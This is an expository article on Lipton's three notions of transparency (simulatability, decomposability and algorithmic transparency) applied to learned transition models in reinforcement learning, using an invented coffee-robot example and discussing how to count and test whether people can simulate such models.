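# Simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency in learned reinforcement learning models

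## Learned transition models and the three kinds of transparency

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Some agents also learn a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Researchers use three labels for how far people can understand such a model: simulatable, decomposable and algorithmically transparent. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) set out all three, mainly for supervised learning, where a model learns from examples paired with correct answers.

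### Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning usually describes the agent's task as a Markov decision process. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2018) defines this process by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T, a reward function R, a distribution over starting states and a discount γ between 0 and 1. At each time step, the agent observes a state s and picks an action a. The environment then returns a next state s′, with probability T(s′ | s, a), and a numerical reward R(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

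In an invented example, an office robot fetches coffee for one user. Six yes/no variables describe the state: whether the user has coffee, whether the robot has coffee, whether the robot is in the office (if not, it is at the café), whether it has an umbrella, whether it is raining and whether the robot is wet. This gives 2⁶ = 64 states. The robot's four actions are to move, buy coffee, deliver it and take the umbrella. A delivery in the office succeeds nine times out of ten, and otherwise the coffee spills. The robot earns a reward of 1 when the user gets coffee. The setting follows Coffee Robot, a small test problem that *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) describes with six variables and four actions of the same kind, but the probabilities here are made up.

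The rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state is its policy. A good policy earns a high return, the sum of present and future rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which the discount makes later rewards count for less. The value V(s) of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there on. For the best possible policy, the values satisfy Bellman's equation:

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

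The equation weights each possible next state by its transition probability, so solving it directly requires T or an estimate of it.

All this assumes that the agent can see the state. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a robot in a maze that sees only what is in front of it. Such an agent has to build an internal state from past observations, and a transition model may then predict that internal state instead of anything a person could observe.

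### Learning with and without a model

In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know T and R at the start. A model-free agent never estimates them. Q-learning, a common model-free method, keeps a running estimate of the return for each state and action. After every real step, it adjusts the estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The agent ends up with a policy but no component that predicts what "deliver" will do.

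A model-based agent has a transition model. In the usual procedure, as Murphy describes it, the agent learns the transition and reward functions and then computes a policy from them, often alternating between the two steps so that the current policy determines which data to collect next. The appeal is that this can take fewer interactions than model-free methods, which may need a great many before they find a good policy. Moerland and colleagues define a model as reversible access to the process, meaning that the agent can query any state and action, in any order, and can return to the same state to try something else. Designers can also supply the model by hand. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, plans with the known rules of the game and learns only its policy and value function.

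*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) mentions reports of model-free agents that develop what look like internal representations of the world. These representations are somewhere inside the network that chooses the actions, so there is no separate transition model to label.

The most direct use of a transition model is planning, which lets the robot compare actions without taking them in the real office. Suppose the robot is at the café with coffee, and the discount is 0.9. If a planning program tries "deliver" in the model, the predicted chance that the user gets coffee is zero. If it tries "move" and then "deliver", and the model predicts that moving always works, the chance is 0.9. Because the delivery happens one step later, it is discounted once, and the plan is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

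The same model can also generate training data for the policy. Dyna, a design from around 1990, uses real experience to improve both the policy and the model, then improves the policy further with samples from the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents it as the influential early case. Feeding each predicted state back in as the next input gives a rollout, a prediction several steps long. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) uses "rollout" only for imagined sequences and calls a sequence from the real environment a trajectory. Modern systems rely heavily on rollouts. Murphy reports that DreamerV4 learned its model from 2,500 hours of video of people playing Minecraft, labeled with their keyboard and mouse actions, and that the model was accurate enough to train policies without mixing in real data.

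Less has been written about explanation and checking. Moerland and colleagues cite Waa and colleagues, who generated explanations from planned sequences of states and let users ask why the agent had not followed a different policy. On safety, they cite Aswani and colleagues, who used one model to decide how to explore and another, with bounds on its uncertainty, to verify that the proposed policy was safe. A transition model can also be reused when the task changes, because it does not include reward. When Atkeson and Santamaria changed the reward in a pendulum task after 100 trials, their model-based learner adapted with less new data.

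These uses require extra computation and memory. A learned model also contains errors, which can make training unstable. Moerland and colleagues find that agents with learned models tend to reach lower final performance, though they name MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model, as a counterexample.

### The forms of a learned transition model

The simplest form is a table. The agent counts what happened each time it took action a in state s, and divides:

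T(s′ | s, a) = n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a)

Here n(s, a, s′) is the number of times that s′ followed when action a was tried in state s, and n(s, a) is the number of times a was tried in s. If the robot has delivered 20 times from one state and 18 of those deliveries led to the same next state, the table gives that next state a probability of 0.9. For the coffee robot, the full table has a row for each of the 256 pairs of state and action, and each row has 64 probabilities, one per possible next state. To work out the chance that the user will have coffee, a person has to find the right row and add up the 32 entries in which the user has it. Moerland and colleagues point out that a table grows exponentially with the number of variables, which is why other forms have replaced tables in large problems.

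A factored model avoids the long rows by predicting each variable separately, from the few variables it depends on. The factored model of the coffee robot has one small decision tree for each variable and action. This is the whole tree for "the user has coffee" after "deliver", with the probability that the user has coffee at the next step:

- The user already has coffee: 1
- The user has no coffee:
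  - The robot has no coffee: 0
  - The robot has coffee:
    - The robot is at the café: 0
    - The robot is in the office: 0.9

Rain, wetness and the umbrella do not appear because they do not affect this outcome. To get the probability of a complete next state, a person reads the chosen action's tree for each of the six variables and multiplies the six probabilities, using one minus the tree's probability for any variable that is "no" in that state.

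The multiplication is correct only if the variables change independently of one another, given the current state and action. The assumption does no harm to deliveries in this office, because the robot no longer has the coffee whether it reaches the user or spills. If a failed delivery instead left the coffee with the robot, one tree would give the user a 0.9 chance of having coffee and another would give the robot a 0.1 chance. Multiplying the trees' probabilities would then give a 0.09 chance that both have the same cup and a 0.09 chance that neither does. The full table avoids this error because it can assign 0.9 and 0.1 to the two outcomes that actually occur and zero to the rest.

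Trees like this one date back to at least 1999, when Boutilier, Dean and Hanks's *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) first appeared. Its probability table for an outstanding coffee request has 20 rows, many of them repeating one another. The tree that replaces the table needs one branch for the case that matters, in which the robot has coffee and is in the user's office, and delivery meets the request 95% of the time. The tree groups the remaining cases into a few branches.

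*Chi-square Tests Driven Method for Learning the Structure of Factored MDPs* (Degris, Sigaud and Wuillemin, 2012) describes SPITI, a system that also learns such trees, but from experience, and tests it on Coffee Robot. SPITI starts with empty trees, in effect assuming that no variable depends on any other. As it gathers experience, it looks for the variable that best separates the outcomes, then applies a chi-square test, which checks whether two sets of outcomes differ by more than chance. It adds the branch only if the result exceeds a threshold. The designer chooses this threshold, which controls how large the trees grow.

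To measure the effect, Degris and colleagues had an agent act at random for 4,000 steps and built models from the same record at different thresholds. On Coffee Robot and a factory problem with 17 variables, a high threshold cut the number of nodes by at least half and made the resulting policies only slightly worse. On an artificial problem with noise in every transition, the model shrank from more than 9,000 nodes to fewer than 300, and the smaller model gave the better policy because many of the larger model's extra branches had fitted noise. All of these problems had a structure that trees can exploit, so the results may not hold for other problems.

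Each branch of a tree can also be written as a rule. The useful branch of the delivery tree becomes "if the user has no coffee, the robot has coffee and the robot is in the office, then after 'deliver' the user has coffee with probability 0.9". Boutilier, Dean and Hanks note that rules can often be more compact than trees. Where the state consists of measured quantities, an equation is the natural form. A model of a trolley might predict that its next position equals its present position plus its speed times the length of the time step. The agent fits the equation's coefficients to its data by linear regression.

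Neural networks are now the usual choice for large problems. A network for the coffee robot could take the six variables and the action as numbers, pass them through layers of weighted sums and return six probabilities. The 0.9 for a successful delivery would then result from many weights acting together, rather than being stored in one place. The first design in the Dreamer family, which includes DreamerV4, works from images. It compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts the next latent state from a running memory and the action. Separate networks turn the prediction back into an image and a reward.

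The last form is a computer program. Murphy uses the term code world model for a transition model written in a language such as Python, and notes that large language models can produce one from recorded trajectories. A program for the coffee robot would have an `if` statement in place of the delivery tree. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, use the related term readable world model for a representation that coding agents can examine and reason about. They study the environment's actual source code, which is not learned. WorldCoder, an earlier system they discuss, is more relevant here because it uses a language model to write the program from the agent's interaction experience, and then plans with it.

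### Lipton's three notions of transparency

Lipton complained that papers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He divided interpretability into transparency ("how does the model work?") and post-hoc explanation ("what else can the model tell me?"). He distinguished three levels of transparency: the entire model, its individual parts, and the algorithm that trained it.

Simulatability concerns the entire model. Lipton wrote that, in the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once. In his more practical version, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. He acknowledged that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought the limits of human cognition restrict the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. He saw that a decision tree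 could be judged either by its total size or by the length of the path to a single answer, which may be short even when the tree is huge.

Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation in a model to have an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a medical decision tree stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Even a simple model fails this test if its inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered features. Lipton warned against taking the intuitive explanation at face value. In a linear model, for example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

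Algorithmic transparency concerns the training algorithm. For linear models, researchers understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on new datasets. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep learning, whose training methods worked well for reasons researchers did not understand. Later authors have also used the term in another sense.

A model can satisfy one notion of transparency and fail another. Lipton acknowledged that linear models are more algorithmically transparent than deep networks, but to match their accuracy, linear models often need hand-engineered inputs, which makes them lose decomposability. He also did not consider any family of models inherently interpretable, because a very deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

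Post-hoc explanations are added to a finished model without changing it. Lipton's examples include explanations in words, pictures of what a network has learned, similar cases from the training data, and simpler models that imitate the original near a single input. Another is the saliency map, which marks the parts of an image where a change would most affect the output. For a neural model of the coffee robot, such a method might show that the prediction for the user depends most on whether the robot has coffee. A person can read this directly from the delivery tree.

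The added explanation may also be wrong about the model. Lipton gives an example from reinforcement learning, in which Krening and colleagues trained one model to choose actions and another to put its strategy into words. The second model learned to reproduce explanations that human players had given, so its output could sound plausible without describing how the agent had decided. Lipton did not treat the boundary between transparency and post-hoc explanation as absolute, since some post-hoc methods are meant to show what a model's parameters do. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) makes much the same distinction in other terms, calling interpretability a passive quality of a model and explainability an active effort to give insight into it from outside.

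Lipton left reinforcement learning to future work, but his definitions fit a transition model more easily than they fit a whole agent, because learning such a model is essentially a supervised learning problem, according to Moerland and colleagues. The state and action are the input, and the next state the agent observed is the target. However, supervised learning does not usually involve rollouts. Lipton describes a person using a model's parameters to work out one prediction, whereas a planner may chain together dozens, each starting from the result of the one before.

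## Choosing the definition, the component and the reader

Before testing whether a transition model is simulatable, decomposable or algorithmically transparent, a person has to decide what each term means, which component of the agent it covers and who has to understand that component. Published work differs on all three points, so a term that applies to a model in one paper may not apply to the same model in another.

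### Separate and nested definitions

Lipton treated simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency as separate properties, so a model can have one and lack another. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, instead arranged the three as nested levels, in which every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. Several later papers adopted their definitions.

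Each level adds a requirement. An algorithmically transparent model must be open to mathematical analysis. A decomposable model must also consist of parts that a person can understand without further tools, and a simulatable model must also be compact enough for a person to reason about as a whole. A model therefore drops to a lower level as it grows. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe a small decision tree with meaningful inputs as simulatable. A tree too large to take in is only decomposable, and an even larger tree with complicated inputs is only algorithmically transparent.

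The meaning of "algorithmic transparency" has changed. Lipton asked whether researchers understand the learning procedure (the learner sense). Barredo Arrieta and colleagues ask whether the user can understand how the model gets from an input to an output (the model sense). They acknowledge that the term "can be seen in different ways", and their reasons for calling a model transparent or opaque mix the two senses. They count a linear model as transparent because people can understand its error surface, and a deep network as opaque because its training can only approximate a solution.

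The error surface gives the model's error on the training data for every possible setting of its parameters. Its shape helps a researcher tell whether training will find the best setting, but it does not show how the trained model turns an input into an output. A trained network does this through a known sequence of calculations, even if that sequence may be hard to follow. The reasons given for excluding deep networks therefore concern the learner sense, although the definition uses the model sense.

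Belle and Papantonis (2020) also use the model sense in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*. Their example is a nearest-neighbour model, which finds the stored case most similar to a new one and copies its answer. For the coffee robot, such a model would store every step the robot had taken and look up the most similar state in which it took the same action. A person can understand this procedure even if the store holds a million steps. But when they explain why neural networks fail, they too point to the difficulty of training them.

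In *NEWRON*, Siciliano, Bucarelli and colleagues (2021) combined the two senses of algorithmic transparency by requiring the user to understand both how the algorithm arrived at the parameters and how the model produces its output. Their redesigned artificial neuron compares each input with a threshold before adding up the results, which lets people read some of the trained networks as rules. They cite the nested scheme, under which every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent, but describe their own networks as decomposable and only "in some cases" algorithmically transparent.

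### Two small models that test the nesting

Suppose that the office robot's log has lost its variable names, and the agent learns the delivery tree from columns labelled x₁ to x₆. The tree gives the probability that x₁ will be "yes" after "deliver":

- x₁ is yes: 1
- x₁ is no:
  - x₂ is no: 0
  - x₂ is yes:
    - x₃ is no: 0
    - x₃ is yes: 0.9

A person can reach any prediction with at most three questions, so the tree passes Lipton's practical test for simulatability. It is not decomposable, because his definition rules out anonymous inputs and nobody can tell what x₁, x₂ and x₃ stand for. A model can therefore be simulatable under his definitions without being decomposable.

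Barredo Arrieta and colleagues can avoid this problem because their description of a simulatable tree includes inputs whose meaning is easy to understand. By that standard, the anonymous tree is not simulatable and the nesting holds. But readers can then no longer tell from the word "simulatable" whether a person can carry out the calculation. A three-question tree without variable names and a tree with ten thousand branches both fail the standard, although restoring the names would make only the small tree simulatable.

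Another case separates the model from the way it was learned. Symbolic regression is a method that searches through mathematical expressions for one that fits the data. Suppose it returns this formula for a trolley, with a time step of 0.1 seconds:

next position = position + 0.1 × speed

Anyone can calculate the formula's output, and every term has a plain meaning. But suppose the search makes random changes to its formulas, keeps the ones that fit better and stops after five minutes. The formula is then not algorithmically transparent in the learner sense, because nobody can prove that the search will find the best formula or return the same one on a second run.

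Linear regression could have produced the same formula from the same data. Its training has a unique solution as long as none of its inputs can be calculated from the others, so the formula would then count as algorithmically transparent. Two identical models can therefore differ in algorithmic transparency, because in the learner sense the term describes the procedure that produced them. A formula's simplicity doesn't guarantee anything about that procedure.

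| Model | A person can work it out | Every part has a meaning | Learner sense | Model sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tree with anonymous inputs | Yes | No | Depends on how the agent grew it | Yes |
| Small formula from a search without guarantees | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Under Lipton's definitions, the nesting fails at both levels, as the two cases show. It holds under the later definitions, but only because they require a simulatable model to have meaningful inputs and no longer apply "algorithmically transparent" to the learner. Under either set of definitions, if a person can work through a model by hand, its path from input to output can also be analysed mathematically. Calling a simulatable model algorithmically transparent in the model sense therefore adds almost nothing.

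The learner sense adds something, especially in reinforcement learning, where an agent that keeps exploring routinely retrains on new data. Lipton thought that a guarantee about training could give some confidence in a model that retrains automatically. If the coffee robot relearns its trees every night, we can read today's delivery tree and still not know what tomorrow's will look like. This is a reason to keep the three properties separate and to state which sense of algorithmic transparency a label uses.

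### The nested scheme in use

In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) applied the nested scheme to a simulated vessel. A neural network with two hidden layers of 400 neurons had learned to dock the vessel using nine inputs, including the distance to the berth, the vessel's velocities and the position of the nearest obstacle. The network's five outputs set the forces of three thrusters and the angles of two of them. The network's policy was hard to understand, so the researchers built a linear model tree to imitate it. Each branch of the tree tests one input against a threshold, and each leaf contains linear formulas for the outputs.

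Gjærum and colleagues argued that a linear model tree with understandable inputs is always decomposable and algorithmically transparent, and that it can be simulatable if it is not too deep. Their tree had 681 leaves at depths of 5 to 15, and they concluded that for practical purposes it was decomposable but not simulatable. The tree copies a policy, so it is a post-hoc explanation rather than a transition model, but the three terms would apply to a transition model in the same way.

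That verdict depends on counting the whole tree. Each leaf holds five formulas, each with nine coefficients and a constant, and the tree contains up to 34,050 numbers in total. A single prediction needs at most 15 comparisons and 45 multiplications, which a patient person with a calculator could manage. Lipton had noted that a large tree may need little work for a single prediction, as the docking tree does.

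The label "algorithmically transparent" depends even more on the definition. Gjærum and colleagues applied it to their tree because mathematical tools can analyse the tree, which is the sense of the term that concerns the model. They also explained that their training procedure is greedy, choosing the best split available now without considering later ones. It may therefore miss an excellent split that comes after a poor one, and they could not guarantee the best tree overall. They added random variation of up to 2% to the choice of thresholds and of the next node to split, so that every run produces a different tree. This training procedure does not meet the standard that Lipton set with linear models.

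The label "decomposable" needs some care here, because a person may understand every number in the tree and still have trouble understanding the vessel's manoeuvre. Gjærum and colleagues used the leaf formulas to show how much each input contributed to each output, but pointed out that these contributions ignore the branches leading to the leaf. The five outputs also steer the same vessel, and two pairs of them control the same thrusters, so explaining one output at a time leaves out their combined effect.

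The labels also apply only to the tree, not to the network it copies. Over 1,000 simulated episodes, the tree's average error was about 8% to 9% of each output's range. When the tree steered the vessel itself, it failed about 3% more often than the network. The two differed most in situations where the network failed, which is when someone would particularly want an explanation.

Current work does not follow either scheme consistently. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared interpretable models on 216 datasets and gave each method one primary label: simulatable for decision trees and symbolic regression, decomposable for linear models, and algorithmically transparent for nearest-neighbour models. They cite Lipton for the three notions but define algorithmic transparency in the model sense, as a mathematical process from input to output that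 people can scrutinise.

A single label leaves out information that both schemes would include. Linear regression is Lipton's example of algorithmic transparency, but its label in this comparison is only "decomposable". A reader cannot tell whether linear regression failed the other tests or whether the label gives only its main feature.

The comparison also gives a good reason to keep the learner sense of algorithmic transparency. Billa and colleagues tested ordinary decision trees, grown by a greedy procedure, alongside a method that searches for a provably optimal sparse tree. Both kinds of tree are "simulatable", so that label does not show that only the second method guarantees an optimal tree. The optimal method took roughly a hundred times as long to train, though it also produced smaller trees.

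### Labelling each component

A reinforcement learning agent has several components, and a label for the whole agent can hide differences between them. Glanois and colleagues list the components as the inputs and their processing, the transition and preference models, and the policy or value functions. The preference model is usually the reward function, but it can take other forms, such as a logic program.

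Glanois and colleagues argue that a whole agent would be simulatable only if its inputs, reward model, way of making decisions and possibly its transition model were all simple. Practical problems rarely allow this, so almost no useful agent would be simulatable. They conclude that applying the three definitions to the whole agent gives no interesting insight, and that applying them to each component is more revealing. An agent could then have simple inputs, a simulatable reward model, and a decomposable transition model and policy.

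They present this as their opinion, but it is easy to see why a single label would be uninformative. Imagine a coffee robot with these components:

- Inputs: sensors report five of the variables, and a neural network looks at a camera image to decide whether the robot is wet.
- Transition model: a small decision tree predicts each variable for each action.
- Reward model: the robot earns 1 when the user gets coffee.
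- Policy: a neural network chooses the action.

The robot as a whole is not simulatable, because nobody can follow the two networks. If its designers replaced the decision trees with a third network, they would remove the only readable account of what "deliver" does. The label for the whole robot would stay the same, but the loss would be visible if each component had its own label.

However, one component can affect another's label. Decomposability requires meaningful inputs, and the transition trees in this example get the variable "the robot is wet" from the camera network. If that network actually responds to reflections from a shiny floor, the name on the branch is misleading and the tree's label is unreliable. A report on the transition model therefore has to say where its inputs come from.

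Because the parts of an agent depend on one another, Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer (2023), in *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe adding interpretability as learning a policy that has at least one of Lipton's properties. They look at interpretability "through the lens of decomposability", and check whether the pieces a method works with are individually simulatable or make the choice of action more transparent. They do not propose a formal measure because they think one might be too subjective.

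Their emphasis on the policy is reasonable if the question is why an agent acted as it did. A policy network trained on samples from a transition model can behave differently from a planner using the same model, so reading the transition model may not explain the action. If the question is what the agent predicts will happen, the transition model is the component to examine, and it makes sense to label it separately.

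Mohan and colleagues use "decomposability" in two senses in their survey. When they summarise Lipton, they mean that people intuitively understand the individual parts. In their own framework, they mean that a system divides into smaller subsystems that people can analyse, and perhaps learn, more or less independently. Their spectrum runs from a single latent representation, through several factors and the relations between them, to separate modules with their own policies. A latent representation can fall on this spectrum even if none of its numbers means anything to a person.

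The coffee robot's transition model can fit one meaning of "decomposable" much better than the other. If six neural networks each predict one variable, the model divides into subsystems, but nobody can read the calculations inside them. Such a model is at best partially decomposable in Lipton's sense, because only the role of each part is known. The full table of 256 rows does not divide the state into factors, yet every entry has a plain meaning. Someone who reads that a model is "decomposable" therefore needs to check whether the claim is that it divides into subsystems or that its parts have a plain meaning.

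### Choosing the reader

Glanois and colleagues stress that what people find intelligible depends on who they are, and that a user, a system designer and a legislator may have completely different needs. Except when discussing explanations, they generally take the view of the system designer, by which they mean an AI engineer or researcher. Their survey's labels therefore describe what is intelligible to specialists.

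Barredo Arrieta and colleagues include the audience in their definition of explainable AI. They consider linear and logistic regression transparent on all three levels, but add that a non-expert may still need a visualisation to understand these models. They cite a study in which people estimated outcomes correctly in 10% of cases when the results were given as probabilities and in 46% when they were given as natural frequencies. In the delivery tree, this would be the difference between "0.9" and "nine out of ten deliveries", and the choice may determine whether a reader can use the model.

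The designer of the factored coffee model knows what the variables mean and how to combine the six trees for an action. Given a state, the designer can work out the probability of any complete next state within minutes, so the model is simulatable for the designer. An office manager who operates the robot can probably follow the delivery tree too, but may not know that a complete prediction requires multiplying six probabilities, or that this is valid only if the variables change independently. For the manager, each tree may be simulatable while the model as a whole is not.

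Belle and Papantonis describe regulators as inspecting a model's reliability and the effect of its decisions on customers. To approve the robot, a regulator might need to know that no action has an unacceptable outcome in any of the 64 states. For that, the size of the whole model matters more than the length of one path through one tree. The model has 24 trees, one for each combination of variable and action. If the robot relearns them every night, the regulator also has to ask about the learning procedure, because an inspection covers only the trees that existed at the time.

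Decomposability also depends on the reader. The docking tree's inputs include distances measured from the vessel's own position and heading, and its outputs include the angles of rotating thrusters. Gjærum and colleagues assume that people, "or at least domain experts", understand these quantities. A marine engineer probably does, but a port official with legal training may not. The researchers leave it to future work to make such trees understandable to several kinds of users.

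This does not make the labels arbitrary. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept that it is hard to measure objectively whether someone has understood an explanation, but note that some aspects of a model, such as its number of parameters, are easy to count. A label can combine such a count with a description of the reader. Others can test a claim like "simulatable for an engineer who has the variable names and a calculator". It also helps to say when the reader is a coding agent, as in some recent work, because an agent can read far more code than a person can.

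### Whether "interpretable" names a single aim

A more basic objection is that people who ask for interpretable models want different things. Lipton argued that the demand arises when what training optimises, usually predictive accuracy, differs from what matters when people use the model. Their goals include trusting the model, discovering causes, knowing whether it will work in new conditions, getting useful information from it and checking that it is fair. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues later listed nine goals and found hardly any agreement among the papers they reviewed about which ones an explainable model should meet.

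*Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* cites the philosopher Krishnan, among others, for the complaint that the field does not agree on its terms. Krishnan goes further, arguing that "interpretable" and similar words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and so are of little use in solving the problems that led people to call for interpretability. If the worry is that an algorithm will fail or discriminate, it may be more productive to address the failure or discrimination directly. For example, an owner worried about a coffee robot's spills could count them.

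Lipton required anyone who calls a model interpretable to fix a specific definition, and noted that researchers can then show directly whether a model satisfies a form of transparency. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* likewise argues for defining the disputed terms. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, think philosophers can help, since computer scientists already explain interpretability in terms of understanding and explanation. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, proposes distinguishing kinds of interpretability by which part of machine learning people want to explain and which part they use to explain it. This would separate a claim about a trained transition model from a claim about its learning procedure, even when both are called transparency claims.

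These replies answer the charge of vagueness better than the charge of uselessness. A precise definition makes "simulatable" testable, but does not show that anyone benefits from a simulatable model. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote addresses this by tying the problem to particular purposes. He argues that opacity matters in medicine insofar as it may prevent models from working reliably in new settings or clinicians from making good decisions with them. On this view, a label is worth having if it helps with a specific purpose.

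Lipton retells a medical case in which transparency could help. A model trained by Caruana and colleagues predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because they had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed treatment most urgently, asthma patients would have received less aggressive treatment, and the prediction would no longer have been true.

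A transition model can contain the same mistake. Suppose the coffee robot has no rain sensor, and the person who used to control it had it take the umbrella only on rainy days. The robot got wet more often when it had the umbrella, so the agent learns a tree in which carrying the umbrella makes the robot more likely to get wet. Counting prediction errors would not reveal the mistake as long as that person stayed in control. A planner using the tree would send the robot into the rain without the umbrella. An office manager who could read the branch might notice the mistake before that happened.

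## Testing whether a person can simulate the model

Lipton did not say how to test whether a person can work out a model's prediction in reasonable time, and Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, point out that no specific protocol exists. Experimenters have still worked in broadly similar ways, which a tester can adapt to a transition model:

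1. Choose the reader, the aids the reader may use, the time allowed and the error tolerated.
2. Count the size of the whole model.
3. Count the steps of one prediction, and of a rollout if the agent uses rollouts.
4. Give suitable people the model with a set of states and actions, ask them to predict the outputs, and score their answers.

The counts come before the experiment because they take little effort and can rule out a model before anyone recruits participants. For example, a person cannot work through a million weights in ten minutes. A low count does not guarantee that people will succeed, so the tester still has to try the model on people.

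For the coffee robot, suppose the reader is an engineer who has the variable names, a calculator and ten minutes, and whose answer must be within 0.01 of the model's. The tester also has to decide what the engineer should predict, such as the chance that the user will have coffee, the separate chances for all six variables, or the probability of one complete next state. In each case the engineer passes by reproducing the model's output, even if the model is wrong about the office.

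### Size and the cost of one prediction

Lipton distinguishes a model's total size from the work needed for one prediction, and a model can count as simulatable by one measure but not the other. The coffee robot's full table holds 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 probabilities, but the engineer needs only one row to make a prediction.

Suppose each of the factored model's 24 trees is at most three tests deep. Each tree then has at most 2³ = 8 leaves, so the whole model has at most 24 × 8 = 192 leaves. A complete prediction uses the six trees for the chosen action and takes up to 6 × 3 = 18 tests, plus five multiplications.

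| Model | Total size | Work for one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 16,384 probabilities | Find one row |
| 24 trees | At most 192 leaves | Up to 18 tests, then five multiplications |

If it takes five seconds to read an entry or make a test, the engineer could read all 192 leaves in 16 minutes but would need almost 23 hours to read the table. A single prediction from the trees would take a minute and a half, plus the time for the multiplications. With a ten-minute limit, the engineer could make one prediction from either model in time. Reading the whole model would exceed the limit by six minutes for the trees and by most of a day for the table, a difference that the word "simulatable" alone does not convey.

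The counts also depend on the question and the state. To find the chance that the user will have coffee, the engineer needs at most three tests using one tree, but has to add up half a row using the table. In the delivery tree, half of the 64 states need only one test because the user already has coffee, a quarter need two and a quarter need three, for an average of 1.75. It makes sense to report both the maximum and the average, since a tester who picked easy states would overestimate what people can do.

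### Rollouts

To follow one path through a ten-step rollout with fixed actions, the engineer makes up to 10 × 18 = 180 tests. At five seconds each, 180 tests take 15 minutes. The engineer would run out of time, even though each of the ten predictions is easy.

One path is enough only if the model gives a single next state each time. If every action can either work or fail, ten steps give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible paths. To write them all out, the engineer must make predictions from 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 states along the way, which takes up to 18,414 tests.

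The engineer can save work by merging paths that reach the same state at the same step. Because the robot has only 64 states, the number of states to work from grows from 1 to at most 32 over the first six steps and is at most 64 in each of the last four. That is at most 319 states and 5,742 tests, or about eight hours of work. Merging may help much less in a larger model, because 20 yes/no variables give over a million states and two paths may never reach the same one at the same step.

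Mistakes also add up over a rollout. A person who gets 95% of single predictions right would get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, assuming the mistakes are independent. To get ten in a row right 90% of the time, the person would have to get about 99% of single predictions right. After an early mistake, every later prediction starts from the wrong state. If a policy chooses the actions during the rollout, the person has to simulate the policy as well.

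Evaluators should therefore judge a transition model's simulatability separately for one step and for many steps. For many steps, they should report how long the rollout is and whether the person follows one path or all of them. Under the limits chosen here, the coffee robot's trees look simulatable for one step but not for ten.

### What the counts leave out

Experiments with people are expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, looked for measurements a computer could make instead. They studied policies, not transition models. They used the time a policy takes to choose an action to measure the work needed for one prediction, and the policy's length in bytes to measure its total size. They measured about 40,000 simple policies, which they had trained to imitate strong neural networks. These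 were linear formulas, decision trees, oblique trees (whose branches test a weighted sum of several inputs) and small networks.

A single command in a policy's code may run thousands of multiplications, which can make it hard to see how much work the policy involves. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrote each policy as a plain Python program that writes out every step in order, which they call unfolding. Before unfolding, policies of the same type gave almost the same measurements even when their parameter counts differed widely. Afterwards, trees took less time than networks, but networks could take up less space than trees with a similar number of parameters. Which type is easier to simulate therefore depends on whether the tester is interested in one prediction or the whole model.

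The timings agree with earlier studies in which people found trees easier to understand than networks, and Kohler and colleagues treat this as support for their method. But they tested no people themselves, and operations that are slow for a person can be fast for a computer. A processor can multiply two long decimals about as quickly as it compares them, while a person takes much longer to multiply them. Program size in bytes can also mislead, because renaming a variable from `x3` to `robot_in_office` makes a program longer but easier to read.

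A transition model also predicts more than a policy does, because it returns a value for every state variable. Even for policies, Kohler and colleagues found that the number of state variables predicted a good policy's score on either measurement better than any other attribute of the task. None of their simple policies reached the score that counted as solving Seaquest, an Atari game that they described with 180 state variables. A transition model of that game with a three-test tree for each variable would need up to 540 tests per step.

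An operator may have to work through a policy again at every step, so Kohler and colleagues added up the computing time over whole episodes. They found that this did not change how the policies traded simplicity against reward. But in some tasks the policy determines how long an episode lasts, so a policy that finishes sooner will seem simpler. A tester working with a transition model can avoid this by fixing the length of the rollout.

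Virgolin and colleagues surveyed people to find out which features make a formula hard to understand. They generated 1,000 formulas at random and collected 2,672 answers from 334 respondents. Each respondent answered four multiple-choice questions on simulatability and four on decomposability. In one simulatability question, respondents saw the formula (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14), with x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28, and chose which of four numbers was closest to the output. The numerator is 41 and the cosine is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41.

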